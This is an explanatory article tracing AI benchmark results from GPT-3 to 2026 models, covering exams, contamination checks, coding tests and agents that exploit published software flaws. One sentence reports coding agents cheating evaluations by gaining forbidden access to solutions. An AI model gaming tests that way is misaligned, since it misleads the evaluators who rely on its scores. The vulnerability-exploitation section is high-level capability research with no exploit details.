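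GPT-3's results also varied widely by subject. It got 69% in US foreign policy and 26% in college chemistry, and nine of its ten worst subjects involved mathematics or calculation. It did better in college medicine (47.4%) than in elementary mathematics (29.9%), although people learn elementary mathematics first. In one demonstration, GPT-3 correctly spelled out PEMDAS, the American acronym for the order of arithmetic operations, but then completed "(1 + 1) × 2 =" with 3 instead of 4.

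The model's confidence was also not a good guide to whether it was right. The average probability it gave to its answers differed from its accuracy by up to 24 percentage points in some subjects. When asked how many chromosomes a human body cell has, it wrongly gave a probability of 97.5% to 23, which is the number of pairs.

By the time of GPT-4, models had closed most of the gap to the experts. The best earlier result OpenAI found was 75.2%, from a Google model given extra training on tasks of this kind. OpenAI also used a program to translate the questions into other languages. In 24 of the 26 languages tested, GPT-4 scored higher than any earlier model had in English.

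### Exams written for people

For its other tests, OpenAI used recent official exams or practice exams from study books. On multiple-choice sections, the prompt contained solved questions with explanations, and the model wrote its own explanation before choosing an answer. OpenAI usually had two versions of an exam. It adjusted its method on one, then ran the model once on the other for the final score.

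Apart from the formal essays, which went to hired graders, OpenAI marked the written answers itself, following official rubrics. It then combined the sections using published formulas and looked up what percentage of human test takers had scored lower. On the GRE, for example, the formula for a multiple-choice section is

score = 130 + 40 × share of answers right

GPT-4 got 33 of the 40 quantitative questions right, which makes 163 and puts it at about the 80th percentile.

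Some questions included pictures, which GPT-4 could process and GPT-3.5 could not. In the multiple-choice sections, GPT-3.5 received only a note that an image was missing. On AP Statistics, models without images often responded that the question could not be answered without the graph. It is therefore fairer to compare GPT-3.5 with the GPT-4 runs that also had no images. The numbers in brackets are OpenAI's percentiles.

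| Exam | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4, text only | GPT-4 with images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform Bar Exam (out of 400) | 213 (10th) | 298 (90th) | 298 (90th) |
| LSAT, for law school admission | 149 (40th) | 161 (83rd) | 163 (88th) |
| GRE Quantitative | 147 (25th) | 157 (62nd) | 163 (80th) |
| AP Calculus BC (1 to 5) | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| AP Chemistry (1 to 5) | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| AP Psychology (1 to 5) | 5 | 5 | 5 |
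| Advanced Sommelier, theory | 46% | 77% | 77% |
| AMC 12 (out of 150) | 30 | 48 | 60 |
| AMC 10 (out of 150) | 36 | 36 | 30 |

The gains are very uneven, and part of the reason is the way the exams convert marks into grades. GPT-3.5 already had the top grade in AP Psychology, so GPT-4 could not improve on it. In AP Calculus, moving from 1 to 4 sounds like going from ignorance to near mastery. But GPT-4 earned its 4 with 56% of the multiple-choice questions and half of the free-response points. It was a large improvement, though GPT-4 still got almost half of the exam wrong. (The writing exams, where GPT-4 did not improve at all, are a separate puzzle.)

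GPT-4 scored 30 points on the AMC 10 and GPT-3.5 scored 36, a difference of one question. The AMC 10 and AMC 12 are American school mathematics contests with 25 questions each. According to Art of Problem Solving, a company that sponsors them, a correct answer on the AMC 10 earns 6 points, a blank 1.5 and a wrong answer nothing. The scores therefore correspond to five correct answers for GPT-4 and six for GPT-3.5. Each question has five options, so blind guessing would get about five right, and a blank paper would score 37.5, more than either model.

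This is good evidence that neither model could do these problems, but it does little to show that GPT-4 had become worse at mathematics. On the AMC 12, GPT-3.5 got five questions right, while GPT-4 got eight without images and ten with them. GPT-4 may have improved so much more in AP Calculus because much of an AP exam tests methods taught in class, whereas contest problems usually require a student to find an approach.

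### How good was the bar exam result?

The Uniform Bar Exam, which most American states use to license lawyers, takes 12 hours over two days. Half of its 400 points come from 200 multiple-choice questions. The other half come from six essays and two practical tasks, such as drafting a legal memo from a file of documents. Most of these states require about 270 points to pass.

In *GPT-4 passes the bar exam*, Katz, Bommarito and colleagues (2024) tested OpenAI models on the bar exam with the company's help. On the multiple-choice half, they could not get GPT-2 to process the questions consistently. Three small models from OpenAI's API did no better than guessing, and the model they label GPT-3 got 34.2%. ChatGPT got 49.2% and GPT-4 got 75.7%, while human test takers average about 68%. GPT-4 was strongest in contracts (88.1%) and scored below the human average in constitutional law and torts.

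Two of the researchers, a law professor and a practicing attorney, read the answers to the written half and agreed on marks. They gave GPT-4 an average of 4.2 out of 6 and ChatGPT about 3. GPT-4 connected the law to the facts more reliably, while ChatGPT tended to discuss real but irrelevant rules. GPT-4 still made errors, including one on the Rule Against Perpetuities, a notoriously difficult part of property law. Katz and colleagues put GPT-4's total at 297 points, and OpenAI reports 298.

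Few people have questioned that GPT-4's score is a pass, but its placement at the 90th percentile is much more doubtful. *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance* (Martínez, 2024) points out that the organization behind the exam does not publish percentiles and that OpenAI gave no source for its figure. A footnote in an early draft by Katz and colleagues mentioned a score chart from a recent exam. A chart for the February 2019 exam in Illinois does put a score of 300 at the 90th percentile.

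People take the bar exam in February or July, and most February takers have already failed once. In Illinois, 43% of takers passed a recent February exam, compared with 68% in July. GPT-4's score is at about the 68th percentile on a chart for July takers in Illinois.

Some July takers are also repeating the exam, so Martínez estimated how GPT-4 would rank among people taking it for the first time. He assumed that their scores follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. Official figures imply a mean of 287.6 points, and he calculated the spread from New York's pass rate:

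σ = (x − μ)/z

Here σ is the standard deviation, x is the pass mark, μ is the mean, and z is the pass mark's distance from the mean in standard deviations, calculated from the share of first-time takers who failed. His results imply a standard deviation of roughly 34 points, which puts GPT-4's score of 298 about 0.3 standard deviations above the mean, at the 62nd percentile.

Finally, Martínez compares GPT-4 with people who passed. About 31% of first-time takers score below 270, and 62% score below GPT-4. GPT-4 therefore outscores (62 − 31)/69, or about 45%, of the remaining 69%. His abstract gives this figure as 48%, but his detailed results agree with the calculation.

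| GPT-4 compared with | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| July test takers | 68th percentile | 86th | 48th |
| First-time test takers | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| People who passed | 45th | 69th | 15th |

The 68th percentile is probably the best replacement for OpenAI's figure. It comes from an actual score chart, so it doesn't assume that scores follow a bell curve, although the Illinois exam differed slightly from the uniform one at the time. The comparison with people who passed is more relevant to whether GPT-4 could do a lawyer's job, but it doesn't measure how GPT-4 ranked among everyone who took the test.

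All of these percentiles depend on the written score being right, which Martínez also doubts. The graders did not use the official marking guides and had no reported training as bar examiners. They also knew at first that they were marking a machine's work. They compared its answers with sample answers that Maryland had published as good ones, but nobody knows what marks those had received.

GPT-4's 140 points for writing equal its mark, 4.2 out of 6, multiplied by the 200 points available. In the real exam, examiners rescale the written marks to have about the same average and spread as the multiple-choice scores, so a 4.2 could be worth more or less than 140 points.

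Martínez did confirm the multiple-choice result, with GPT-4 averaging 75.6% over 50 runs, almost exactly the original figure. GPT-4 scored 70.9% when simply told to answer the question and 79.5% when given a detailed prompt with solved examples. It would still pass in most states unless its written score was nearly 30 points too high.

In Reuters' *Stellar or so-so?* (2023), Katz and Bommarito reject the lower percentile and call the 90th conservative, because they had discarded GPT-4's high essay scores and compared GPT-4 with people who took the exam before the pandemic. They suggest that law students learned less during the pandemic, but offer only anecdotal evidence. Neither point answers the objection that many people who take the February exam have failed before.

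GPT-4 did much better than GPT-3.5 by either estimate. Martínez puts GPT-3.5 at about the 1st percentile of July takers, so the gain would be 67 percentile points instead of OpenAI's 80.

### Had GPT-4 seen the questions before?

Past exams and practice questions are online, so a model's training data may include some of them. This is called contamination, and it can make a model look more capable than it is.

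To check whether exam questions had appeared in GPT-4's training text, OpenAI removed the spaces and symbols from each question and picked three random stretches of 50 characters. It counted a question as contaminated if any of the three appeared in the training text. OpenAI then recalculated the score without the contaminated questions, and says it reported the lower of the two scores.

Contamination varied greatly between tests. OpenAI found it in none of the bar exam questions and about 0.6% of a sample of MMLU, but in 39% of the LSAT, 73% of AP US History and 92% of AP English Literature. Tests with more contamination did not generally have inflated scores. On the LSAT, GPT-4 got 64% of the contaminated questions right and 84% of the others, so leaving out the contaminated ones raised its score from 163 to 169.

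One possible reason is that the check covers the question and any accompanying passage, but not the answer. A literature exam may reprint a page from a famous novel, which is likely to be in the training data even if the exam is not. The check would then flag a question that the model had never seen.

The check can also miss questions that the model did see. A reworded or translated copy may share no run of 50 characters with the original. An exact copy of only part of a question can go undetected too. If a third of the question's text appears in the training data, each of the three random stretches has at most a one-in-three chance of falling within that part, so all three will miss it at least about 30% of the time (2/3 × 2/3 × 2/3). OpenAI did not check the post-training data, though it is far smaller and unlikely to contain many exam questions.

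Removing exact copies also leaves the near-copies. Bar exam questions test the same rules year after year, so a model that has read thousands of similar questions is very well prepared. Human candidates practice on old papers too, but Martínez argues that GPT-4 in effect takes a closed-book exam with the book open, because so much of its training text is stored in its parameters. On this view, the score can be genuine and still exaggerate how well GPT-4 would handle an unfamiliar legal problem.

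Hendrycks and colleagues had used another method to check GPT-3 for memorization. A memorized question should be very predictable to a model, and the model should also tend to get it right. They therefore compared how predictable the questions in each subject were with GPT-3's accuracy in that subject. Accuracy was, if anything, lower where the questions were more predictable, which is evidence against widespread memorization. This method can detect familiar questions without access to the training data, but because it compares whole subjects, it could easily miss a few memorized questions.

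### Did the knowledge come from pre-training?

OpenAI had post-trained GPT-4 using human ratings before testing it on these exams, so the ratings might have contributed to its scores. To check, OpenAI also gave the multiple-choice sections of 28 exams to the base model. The base model averaged 73.7% and the post-trained model 74.0%.

Scores on individual exams differed more. Post-training seemed to raise the AP Chemistry score from 58.3% to 71.7%, a difference of eight questions, and to lower the AP Microeconomics score from 90.0% to 76.7%, a difference of four. Because these sections are short and the gains and losses across exams almost cancel out, much of the variation is probably chance.

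GPT-4 probably learned its chemistry and history mainly in pre-training, the text-prediction stage, as OpenAI also concludes. If that knowledge had come from human ratings, the base model should have done clearly worse, and it did not. This fits how the two stages work, since pre-training covers an enormous range of facts, while post-training uses much less data and mostly teaches the model how to respond.

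The comparison is fair partly because the prompt included solved questions. The base model would have been at a disadvantage without them. For a similar reason, OpenAI did not compare the two versions on free-response questions, so the result may not hold for essays.

Post-training did matter for TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. The base model was only slightly better than GPT-3.5, and most of GPT-4's improvement came from post-training. On a sample of MMLU questions, the base model's confidence closely matched its accuracy, unlike GPT-3's, but post-training made confidence a much less reliable guide to whether an answer was right.

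Pre-training is not the same thing as scale, however, since GPT-4 may also have had better text than GPT-3.5.

### Harder exams in 2026

GPT-4 scored within a few points of the expert estimate on MMLU, which left little room to measure improvement in later models. Humanity's Last Exam, from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, is a much harder test that covers many academic fields. When Phan and colleagues introduced it in January 2025, the best model scored 8% on the full set. In November 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 74.2% with tools. The exam's makers also released a refined version with 1,000 questions, on which Claude Opus 5.5 scored 68% in October 2026, as measured by the testing company Artificial Analysis.

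## Writing computer code

A computer can grade a program by running it, so a coding test needs neither a human grader nor a reference answer. On HumanEval, the best-known test of this kind, OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored about zero in 2021 and GPT-4 scored 67% in 2023. But HumanEval covers only short functions, and GPT-4 at first succeeded in only about one of every 75 attempts to repair real software.

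### How HumanEval works

*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) introduced Codex, OpenAI's models for writing code, and HumanEval, a set of 164 Python problems. The model receives the first line of a function, which is a small reusable piece of a program, and a short description of what the function should do, then writes the rest. Software runs the function on tests that are not in the prompt, an average of 7.7 per problem, and the function has to pass all of them.

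The largest Codex model had a 0.9 probability of solving an easy problem, writing a function that adds 1 to every number in a list. The probability fell to 0.17 for a harder problem, summing the odd numbers in even positions, and to 0.005 for writing a function that unscrambles a text, given the code for scrambling it in groups of three letters.

Many earlier tests scored a model's program by how closely its text matched a reference solution. Chen and colleagues found that wrong programs often scored higher on such a measure than working ones. They wrote all the problems in their own test by hand, because Codex was trained on code from GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and GitHub has many solutions to published exercises.

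### One attempt or a hundred

A model may solve a problem on one attempt and fail on the next, so Chen and colleagues report pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts passes the tests. Pass@1 corresponds to asking once, and pass@100 to asking a hundred times with some way to recognize a program that works.

To estimate pass@k for one problem, they generated n programs (200 in their experiments) and counted the number c that passed. Then

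pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n, and the fraction is the chance that k programs picked from the n all fail. Suppose a model writes 10 programs and 2 of them work. For one attempt, the estimate is 1 − 8/10, or 20%. For three attempts, there are C(10, 3) = 120 ways to pick three programs, and C(8, 3) = 56 of those contain only failures. The estimate is 1 − 56/120, or about 53%. The benchmark score is the average of these estimates over all problems.

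The researchers counted combinations because the simpler method gives results that are too low on average. That method uses the 20% directly and calculates 1 − 0.8³, which gives 49%.

### What size did for Codex, and what code did

OpenAI made Codex by training GPT models with up to 12 billion parameters on another 100 billion tokens from 159 gigabytes of public Python code. Before this training, the largest model solved none of the problems with one attempt at each.

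Chen and colleagues report that GPT-3 scored 0% on these 164 problems, but the largest GPT model in their graph has 12 billion parameters, so the figure may not cover the full 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. The score also doesn't mean that GPT-3 couldn't program at all, because they had noticed earlier that it could write simple programs from descriptions. GPT-2 would almost certainly have scored about zero too, since GPT models of similar size did.

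The table shows some of the results. GPT-Neo and GPT-J are open models from outside OpenAI, trained on text that was 8% GitHub code.

| Model | Parameters | One attempt | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Neo | 1.3 billion | 4.8% | 16.3% |
| GPT-Neo | 2.7 billion | 6.4% | 21.4% |
| GPT-J | 6 billion | 11.6% | 27.7% |
| Codex | 12 million | 2.0% | 8.6% |
| Codex | 85 million | 8.2% | 22.4% |
| Codex | 300 million | 13.2% | 36.3% |
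| Codex | 679 million | 16.2% | 41.0% |
| Codex | 2.5 billion | 21.4% | 59.5% |
| Codex | 12 billion | 28.8% | 72.3% |

The Codex rows show the effect of size, because all of these models trained on the same code. A thousandfold increase in parameters raised the score on one attempt from 2.0% to 28.8%, an average of about 9 percentage points per tenfold increase. The loss on unseen code also fell smoothly, by about 9% with each doubling of parameters.

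Average scores on HumanEval rise gradually with model size, without the sudden jump seen in GPT-3's arithmetic, even though HumanEval also gives credit only for completely correct answers. This is probably because its problems vary so much in difficulty that each larger model solves only a few more of them.

At 12 billion parameters, training on code raised the score from 0% to 28.8%. Even the smallest Codex model, with a thousandth as many parameters, beat the 12-billion-parameter GPT model. GPT-J needed 20 times as many parameters as Codex to reach roughly the same score, presumably because so little of its training text was code. Google's PaLM, with 540 billion parameters, was 45 times as large as the 12-billion-parameter Codex model but scored slightly lower, at 26.2%.

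The extra training also took little compute. By the usual approximation, training a 12-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens takes 7.2 × 10²¹ FLOP, about 2% of GPT-3's training compute.

Chen and colleagues found that starting from a GPT model sped up training but gave no better final results than starting from scratch. They had expected GPT-3's knowledge of English to help, since the problems are written in English. The code files, with their comments and descriptions, apparently contained enough English for this test.

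More relevant data helped again. The researchers gathered about 50,000 problems that each required writing a single function, from contest and interview-practice sites and from open-source projects, and removed the ones that Codex could never solve. Further training on the rest raised the largest model's score from 28.8% to 37.7% without changing its size.

### GPT-3.5 and GPT-4

In 2023 OpenAI reported HumanEval scores of 48.1% for GPT-3.5 and 67.0% for GPT-4, or about 79 and 110 of the 164 problems. It tested GPT-4's base model, so post-training cannot explain the gain. Contamination doesn't explain it either, because GPT-4 still scored 65.6% when OpenAI excluded the quarter of the problems it had found in the training data.

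OpenAI has not disclosed how much code GPT-4 trained on, but results from other models suggest that the amount matters a great deal. *A Survey of Large Language Models for Code* (2023) lists HumanEval scores of 23.7% for Meta's general-purpose LLaMA with 65 billion parameters and 33.5% for Code LLaMA, a programming version with only 7 billion. A specialized descendant of Code LLaMA with 34 billion parameters reached 69.5%, slightly above GPT-4. Papers disagree about some of these scores, so a difference of two or three points means little. But if a 34-billion-parameter model can match GPT-4 on HumanEval, a score in the high sixties is not evidence of great scale.

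The same survey reports 47.0% for code-davinci-002, almost exactly GPT-3.5's score. OpenAI has classed code-davinci-002 both as Codex and as a base GPT model. Most of the improvement from GPT-3 to GPT-3.5 on this test therefore seems to be the improvement from GPT-3 to Codex.

### Contest problems

OpenAI also tested both models on harder problems from LeetCode and Codeforces. LeetCode, a website where programmers practice for job interviews, sorts its problems into three levels of difficulty. Codeforces runs timed programming contests and rates participants by their results against each other, as in chess.

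| Test | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 48.1% | 67.0% |
| LeetCode, easy | 12 of 41 (29%) | 31 of 41 (76%) |
| LeetCode, medium | 8 of 80 (10%) | 21 of 80 (26%) |
| LeetCode, hard | 0 of 45 | 3 of 45 (7%) |
| Codeforces rating | 260 | 392 |

GPT-4 improved at every difficulty level, but it scored lower on medium problems than GPT-3.5 did on easy ones. Its HumanEval score was closest to its result on easy problems, and anyone who saw only that score would have greatly overestimated GPT-4's programming ability. OpenAI's contamination check found none of the LeetCode or Codeforces problems in the training data.

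The Codeforces ratings of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 are both below the 5th percentile of participants. OpenAI gave each model ten recent contests of about six problems, with ten attempts per problem. For each contest, it calculated the rating at which the model would settle if it kept repeating the same performance, then averaged these ratings. In about half of the simulations the model solved nothing, which counted as a rating of zero. In its best contest GPT-4 reached about 1300, and GPT-3.5 about 1000. GPT-4's overall rating of 392 is therefore an average of widely varying results, from respectable performances to complete failures.

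Codex had shown the same pattern two years earlier on APPS, a collection of problems that mostly ask for complete programs instead of single functions. With one attempt per problem, the 12-billion-parameter Codex solved 4.1% of the introductory problems, 0.14% of the interview problems and 0.02% of the contest problems.

### Why short functions overstated the models' ability

One reason is that errors accumulate. Chen and colleagues wrote 13 simple instructions for changing a piece of text, such as converting it to lowercase or removing every third character, and asked Codex to write functions that carry out several in a row. Each added instruction cut the pass rate by a factor of two to three. At a factor of 2.5, five more instructions would cut it about a hundredfold, whereas a person who can write a function with two of these steps can usually write one with ten.

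Codex also made mistakes matching instructions to variables. When prompted to add 3 to y, subtract 4 from both x and w, and return the product of w, x, y and z, it wrote a function that never changed w and returned only w multiplied by z. A large program has thousands of places where this can happen, compared with only a few in a HumanEval problem.

Large programs also require work that HumanEval leaves out. Its prompts contain everything the model needs, and its tests define exactly what counts as success. A programmer who receives a bug report, which may be vague, has to find the faulty code, understand how other parts of the program depend on it, and change it without breaking them.

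### GPT-4 and repairs to real software

To build the coding benchmark *SWE-bench*, Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) collected about 90,000 pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program, from 12 popular Python projects on GitHub. They kept those that the project had accepted, that resolved a reported issue, and that came with at least one test that failed before the change and passed after it. That left 2,294 problems.

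The model gets the text of the issue and access to the code from before the fix, and must edit the code. The edit succeeds if it passes the tests for the issue and the tests, typically about 50, for features that already worked. The average project has 438,000 lines of code in about 3,000 files. The human fix changes 33 lines on average, usually in one or two files.

GPT-4's longest context was about 32,000 tokens. Even at one token per line, the average project would be 13 times that length. Jimenez and colleagues therefore used a standard search method to pick files that shared words with the issue, and put as many as would fit into the prompt. With a limit of 27,000 tokens, almost half of the prompts contained none of the files that needed changing.

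Under these conditions GPT-4 Turbo, a later version of GPT-4, resolved 1.31% of the issues, or about 30. GPT-3.5 resolved 0.17%, or about 4. Anthropic's Claude 2 did best among the models available at the time, with 1.96%.

These scores reflect several kinds of failure. Only 27% of GPT-4 Turbo's edits were in a form the software could apply to the code, so most failed before any test ran. GPT-4 resolved 3.4% when the researchers showed it only the lines around the correct location, so finding that location was an obstacle, but GPT-4 usually failed even with this help. Its edits that could be applied averaged 21 lines, compared with 34 for the human ones.

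On a random quarter of the benchmark, GPT-4 resolved 1.96% of the issues from before 2023 and none of the later ones. It may have seen some of the older fixes in training. The difference could also be chance, because a model that resolves 2% of issues has about a 36% chance of resolving none in a set of 50. The other models did about equally well on both groups.

### What tools and reasoning training added

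Jimenez and colleagues deliberately tested the simplest approach, in which the model reads a prompt and writes an edit without running anything. Human programmers, by contrast, almost always search the code, run it, read the error message and try again.

An agent lets a model do the same. A program runs the model's commands, such as opening a file or running the tests, and adds the results to the model's input. The model then chooses its next command. *Can Github issues be solved with Tree Of Thoughts?* (2024) mentions an early example, SWE-agent, which gave a language model its own interface for working with code.

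Running code can help a great deal even without an agent. CodeT has a model write both programs and tests, then uses the tests to choose among the programs. According to OpenAI, GPT-3.5 scored 48.1% on HumanEval alone and 65.8% with CodeT, almost as large an improvement as moving to GPT-4, which scored 67.0% alone. On the introductory APPS problems, Codex went from 4.1% to 22.8% when Chen and colleagues had it write 1,000 programs and discarded those that failed the three examples in the problem description. Neither gain came from scale, since the models' parameters stayed the same.

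Reasoning training changes a model's parameters. The model writes out long chains of thought, and reinforcement learning makes the chains that lead to correct answers more likely. Code suits this method because tests can check millions of attempts without a human. OpenAI trained o3 this way. In an audit of SWE-bench Verified, a 500-problem version of the benchmark, OpenAI counted 138 problems that o3 did not solve consistently over 64 runs. If those were the only such problems, o3 reliably solved the other 72%.

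That is far better than GPT-4's first results, even allowing for the easier set of problems. It is hard to say how much of the improvement came from reasoning training, because o3 presumably had tools in these runs and also differed from GPT-4 in its training data. Reasoning and tools also depend on each other, since a failed test is only useful to a model that can work out what went wrong, and a model that reasons well about code still needs to find the error. Some comparisons use the same model to measure the gains from running tests and sampling many programs, but dividing the whole rise from 1% to over 70% among scale, reasoning training and tools would be guesswork.

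### Why OpenAI gave up on SWE-bench Verified

Some of SWE-bench's tests rejected correct fixes, and some of its issues were too vague to solve. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) presented a subset of problems, each checked by three software engineers. This subset became a standard measure of progress.

By February 2026 the best score on SWE-bench Verified had reached 80.9%, up from 74.9% six months earlier. That month OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) announced that the company would stop reporting scores on the benchmark. At least six engineers had reviewed each of the 138 problems that were difficult for o3, and they judged 59.4% of them to be seriously flawed. In one case the tests required a function called "get_annotation", a name that appears nowhere in the issue, so a correct fix that used any other name would fail.

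About 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark, have these flaws. A model that solved all the others would score about 84%, so the benchmark could measure very little improvement beyond 80.9%.

The benchmark's other problem was contamination. Given a few hints, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 reproduced parts of the original human fixes from memory, and Gemini 3 Flash did so from little more than a problem's ID. GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. At this level, a higher score could simply reflect more memorized answers. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* now labels the benchmark "Flawed" as well.

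### Coding in late 2026

Newer tests measure more than whether code works. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) grades whether a change is good enough to accept into an open-source project. More than 20 open-source developers wrote its tasks based on projects they maintain, and spent over 40 hours on each. A solution gets zero if it fails any essential requirement, and otherwise earns points for meeting a list of criteria.

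Some requirements are not in the instructions. If the same bug exists in two places and the request mentions only one, a careful programmer would fix both, and the grading requires a model to do the same. Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin, finds that models still have trouble working out what users want, respecting unstated constraints, and foreseeing the long-term effects of a change.

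In October 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 45.5% and GPT-6 Astra 42.8% in Cognition's comparison, where no other model got above 29%. In November, Claude Fable 5.2 reached 49.1%, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). These scores are points on a grading scheme, so they can't be compared with GPT-4's 1.31% on SWE-bench. The tasks are also far harder than HumanEval's, so a score under 50% on them represents much more ability than GPT-4's 67% on HumanEval.

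Cheating by coding agents has become a concern. In *AI Coding Agent Benchmarks & Leaderboard*, Artificial Analysis runs its own version of the test and scores any attempt zero if the agent gained forbidden access to the solution.

The size of a program is no longer the obstacle it was for GPT-4. Bun, a tool for running and building JavaScript programs, had 535,496 lines of code in the programming language Zig. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* quotes its creator, Jarred Sumner, as having estimated that a small team would need a full year to rewrite it in another language. Sumner's *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026) describes how he did it in 11 days by supervising Claude agents, with a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5 doing much of the work. The process included trial runs and what Willison (2026), a programmer who blogs about AI, calls "adversarial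 review".

Anthropic owns Bun and employs Sumner, so he is not a neutral source. But Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code has run on the new version of Bun since June 2026, and Willison found traces of that version in his own copy of Claude Code. Sumner reports that startup became 10% faster on Linux and that otherwise "barely anyone noticed".

A rewrite is an unusually well-defined job because the old program shows in full detail what the new one has to do. The agents rarely had to guess what people wanted, whereas FrontierCode's tasks center on such guesses.

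## Finding security vulnerabilities in software

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that an attacker could use, for example to read private data or take over a computer. An exploit is a working method of using one. Finding vulnerabilities takes many of the same skills as repairing software, but a programmer with a bug report knows that something is wrong, while someone looking for a vulnerability may be searching a program that has seemed to work well for years.

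Discussions of AI and hacking often run together four different tasks:

- Explaining a known flaw: the model describes what is wrong and why it matters.
- Spotting a flaw in given code: the model reads a piece of code and points out the mistake, if there is one.
- Building an exploit: the model produces something that uses the flaw, and it either works or doesn't.
- Finding a new flaw in a real system: the model searches a large program or a network for a flaw that nobody has reported.

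Success at one of these tasks is weak evidence of success at another. For example, a model may be able to explain how a type of vulnerability works without being able to find one in software.

OpenAI's security experts tested GPT-4, and the best-known academic experiments began with GPT-3.5, so any account of GPT-2 and GPT-3 is a guess based on what they could do in other areas. GPT-3 could probably have explained common types of flaw, because the web has many articles about them. Either model could have looked for flaws only in short pieces of code, because of its limited context. Writing exploits was probably beyond both, since an exploit usually involves working code, and OpenAI's general-purpose GPT models with up to 12 billion parameters could not write even the short functions in HumanEval. Finding a new flaw in a real system takes many rounds of trying something and looking at the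 result, which does not suit a base model that only continues text.

### What OpenAI's testers found in 2023

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and tested the model until its release in March 2023. The company recruited more than 50 outside experts from many fields, including cybersecurity. OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card* summarizes what they found.

GPT-4 could explain some vulnerabilities if the source code was short enough to fit in its context, just as it could explain other code. It did poorly at building exploits for them. It was also less effective than existing tools at complex work such as finding new flaws. OpenAI blamed the limited context and the model's tendency to make things up. (The experts found it more useful for drafting phishing emails.)

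In one published example, GPT-4 read the code of a small web program and listed five problems, including an outdated way of protecting passwords and a secret key written directly into the code. These are textbook mistakes, and OpenAI picked its examples by hand. Because the code had real flaws, the example also can't show how often GPT-4 raises false alarms about sound code.

OpenAI concluded that GPT-4's cybersecurity abilities were "not vastly superior" to those of earlier models, but it gave no scores, so the size of the difference is unknown. The experts who tested it used an early version with few safety measures, so refusals probably don't explain the weak results.

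### An agent against 15 published flaws

A year later, researchers at the University of Illinois got a very different result in *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities* (Fang, Bindu and colleagues, 2024). They built an agent and ran it with ten language models. A one-day vulnerability is a publicly known flaw that some users have not yet fixed.

The researchers collected 15 software vulnerabilities. Fourteen came from the CVE database, a public catalog of known flaws, and the other came from an academic paper. Thieves had used a version of the flaw from the paper to take $50 million from a cryptocurrency exchange. Eight of the 15 had a severity rating of high or critical. The researchers installed the vulnerable software on isolated machines, gave the agent the public description of each flaw, and allowed it five attempts at each.

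With GPT-4, the agent exploited 13 of the 15 flaws (87%) at least once, with a 40% success rate on a single attempt. It never succeeded with GPT-3.5 or any of eight open models. Two standard vulnerability scanners also found none of the flaws, but this comparison is less informative because the scanners can't build exploits by themselves and could not run on some of the software.

The figure for five attempts is reasonable to quote because an attacker needs to succeed only once, but it makes the model look much better than the 40% success rate for a single attempt. Each attempt cost $3.52 on average, so at the 40% rate a successful exploit cost about $8.80. Fang and colleagues compare this with $25 for a human expert, but they assumed half an hour's work at $50 an hour and did not time anyone.

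One of the two failures involved a flaw in a website whose menus the agent could not navigate. In the other, the detailed description of the flaw was in Chinese, which may have confused the agent, whose instructions were in English.

OpenAI's experts had found GPT-4 poor at building exploits, but it did well in the Illinois experiment, partly because the experiment used a slightly different model. That version had training data up to November 2023, so it must have been newer than the one the experts tested. The agent also let the model correct itself after a failed command, and the researchers told it what to look for.

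### What the public descriptions gave away

The descriptions made the biggest difference. When Fang and colleagues removed them, GPT-4 exploited only 1 of the 15 flaws (7%) in five attempts. It identified the right flaw in 5 of the 15 cases but could exploit only one of them. The drop from 13 to 1 is too large to be due to chance, even with a small sample.

A public description may include the type of flaw and the part of the program that contains it, which removes much of the search. The 87% therefore measures the ability to build an exploit for a known flaw, and gives almost no evidence of whether GPT-4 could find a new one. The researchers conclude that their agent was much better at exploiting flaws than at finding them.

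The ability can do harm even if it depends on having a description of the flaw. Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits*, argue that a large fraction of real-world harm comes from flaws that are already public but not yet patched everywhere. Attackers can see from the patch where the flaw was, so it is realistic to assume they have a description of it.

Memorization cannot explain most of GPT-4's successes, because it exploited 9 of the 11 flaws (82%) that became public after its training data ended. It also exploited all four of the earlier ones. But the agent could search the web, and the experiment does not rule out that other people had already posted working exploits, or something close to them, for some of the newer flaws.

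The sample is a more serious weakness. Even if the 15 flaws had been chosen at random, 13 successes would be compatible with a true rate between about 60% and 98%. They were not chosen at random, because the researchers could use only open-source software and left out flaws they could not reproduce. The researchers also withheld their prompt from the published paper at OpenAI's request. That was a sensible precaution, and they offered to share the prompt privately, but its absence makes the result harder for others to check.

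### Teams of agents without the descriptions

Two months later the same group tried to exploit vulnerabilities without giving the AI descriptions of them. Their single agent had tended to pick one kind of attack and stay with it even when it was failing, so in *Teams of LLM Agents can Exploit Zero-Day Vulnerabilities*, Fang, Bindu and colleagues (2024) divided the work among several agents. One explored a website and made a plan, and others, each specializing in one kind of flaw, carried it out. All of them ran on GPT-4 Turbo.

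In the paper's first version, which gives the number of flaws as 15 but lists only 14, the team of agents exploited 53% of the flaws within five attempts and 33% on a single attempt. A GPT-4 agent working alone, without descriptions of the flaws, exploited about 20% within five attempts. A revised version lowers the team's scores to 42% and 18%, on 14 flaws, and these lower figures are safer to use.

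| | Within five attempts | Single attempt |
|---|---|---|
| First study: GPT-4 with descriptions | 87% | 40% |
| First study: GPT-4 without descriptions | 7% | not given |
| First study: GPT-3.5 with descriptions | 0% | 0% |
| Second study: GPT-4 team without descriptions, first version | 53% | 33% |
| Second study: the same, revised version | 42% | 18% |

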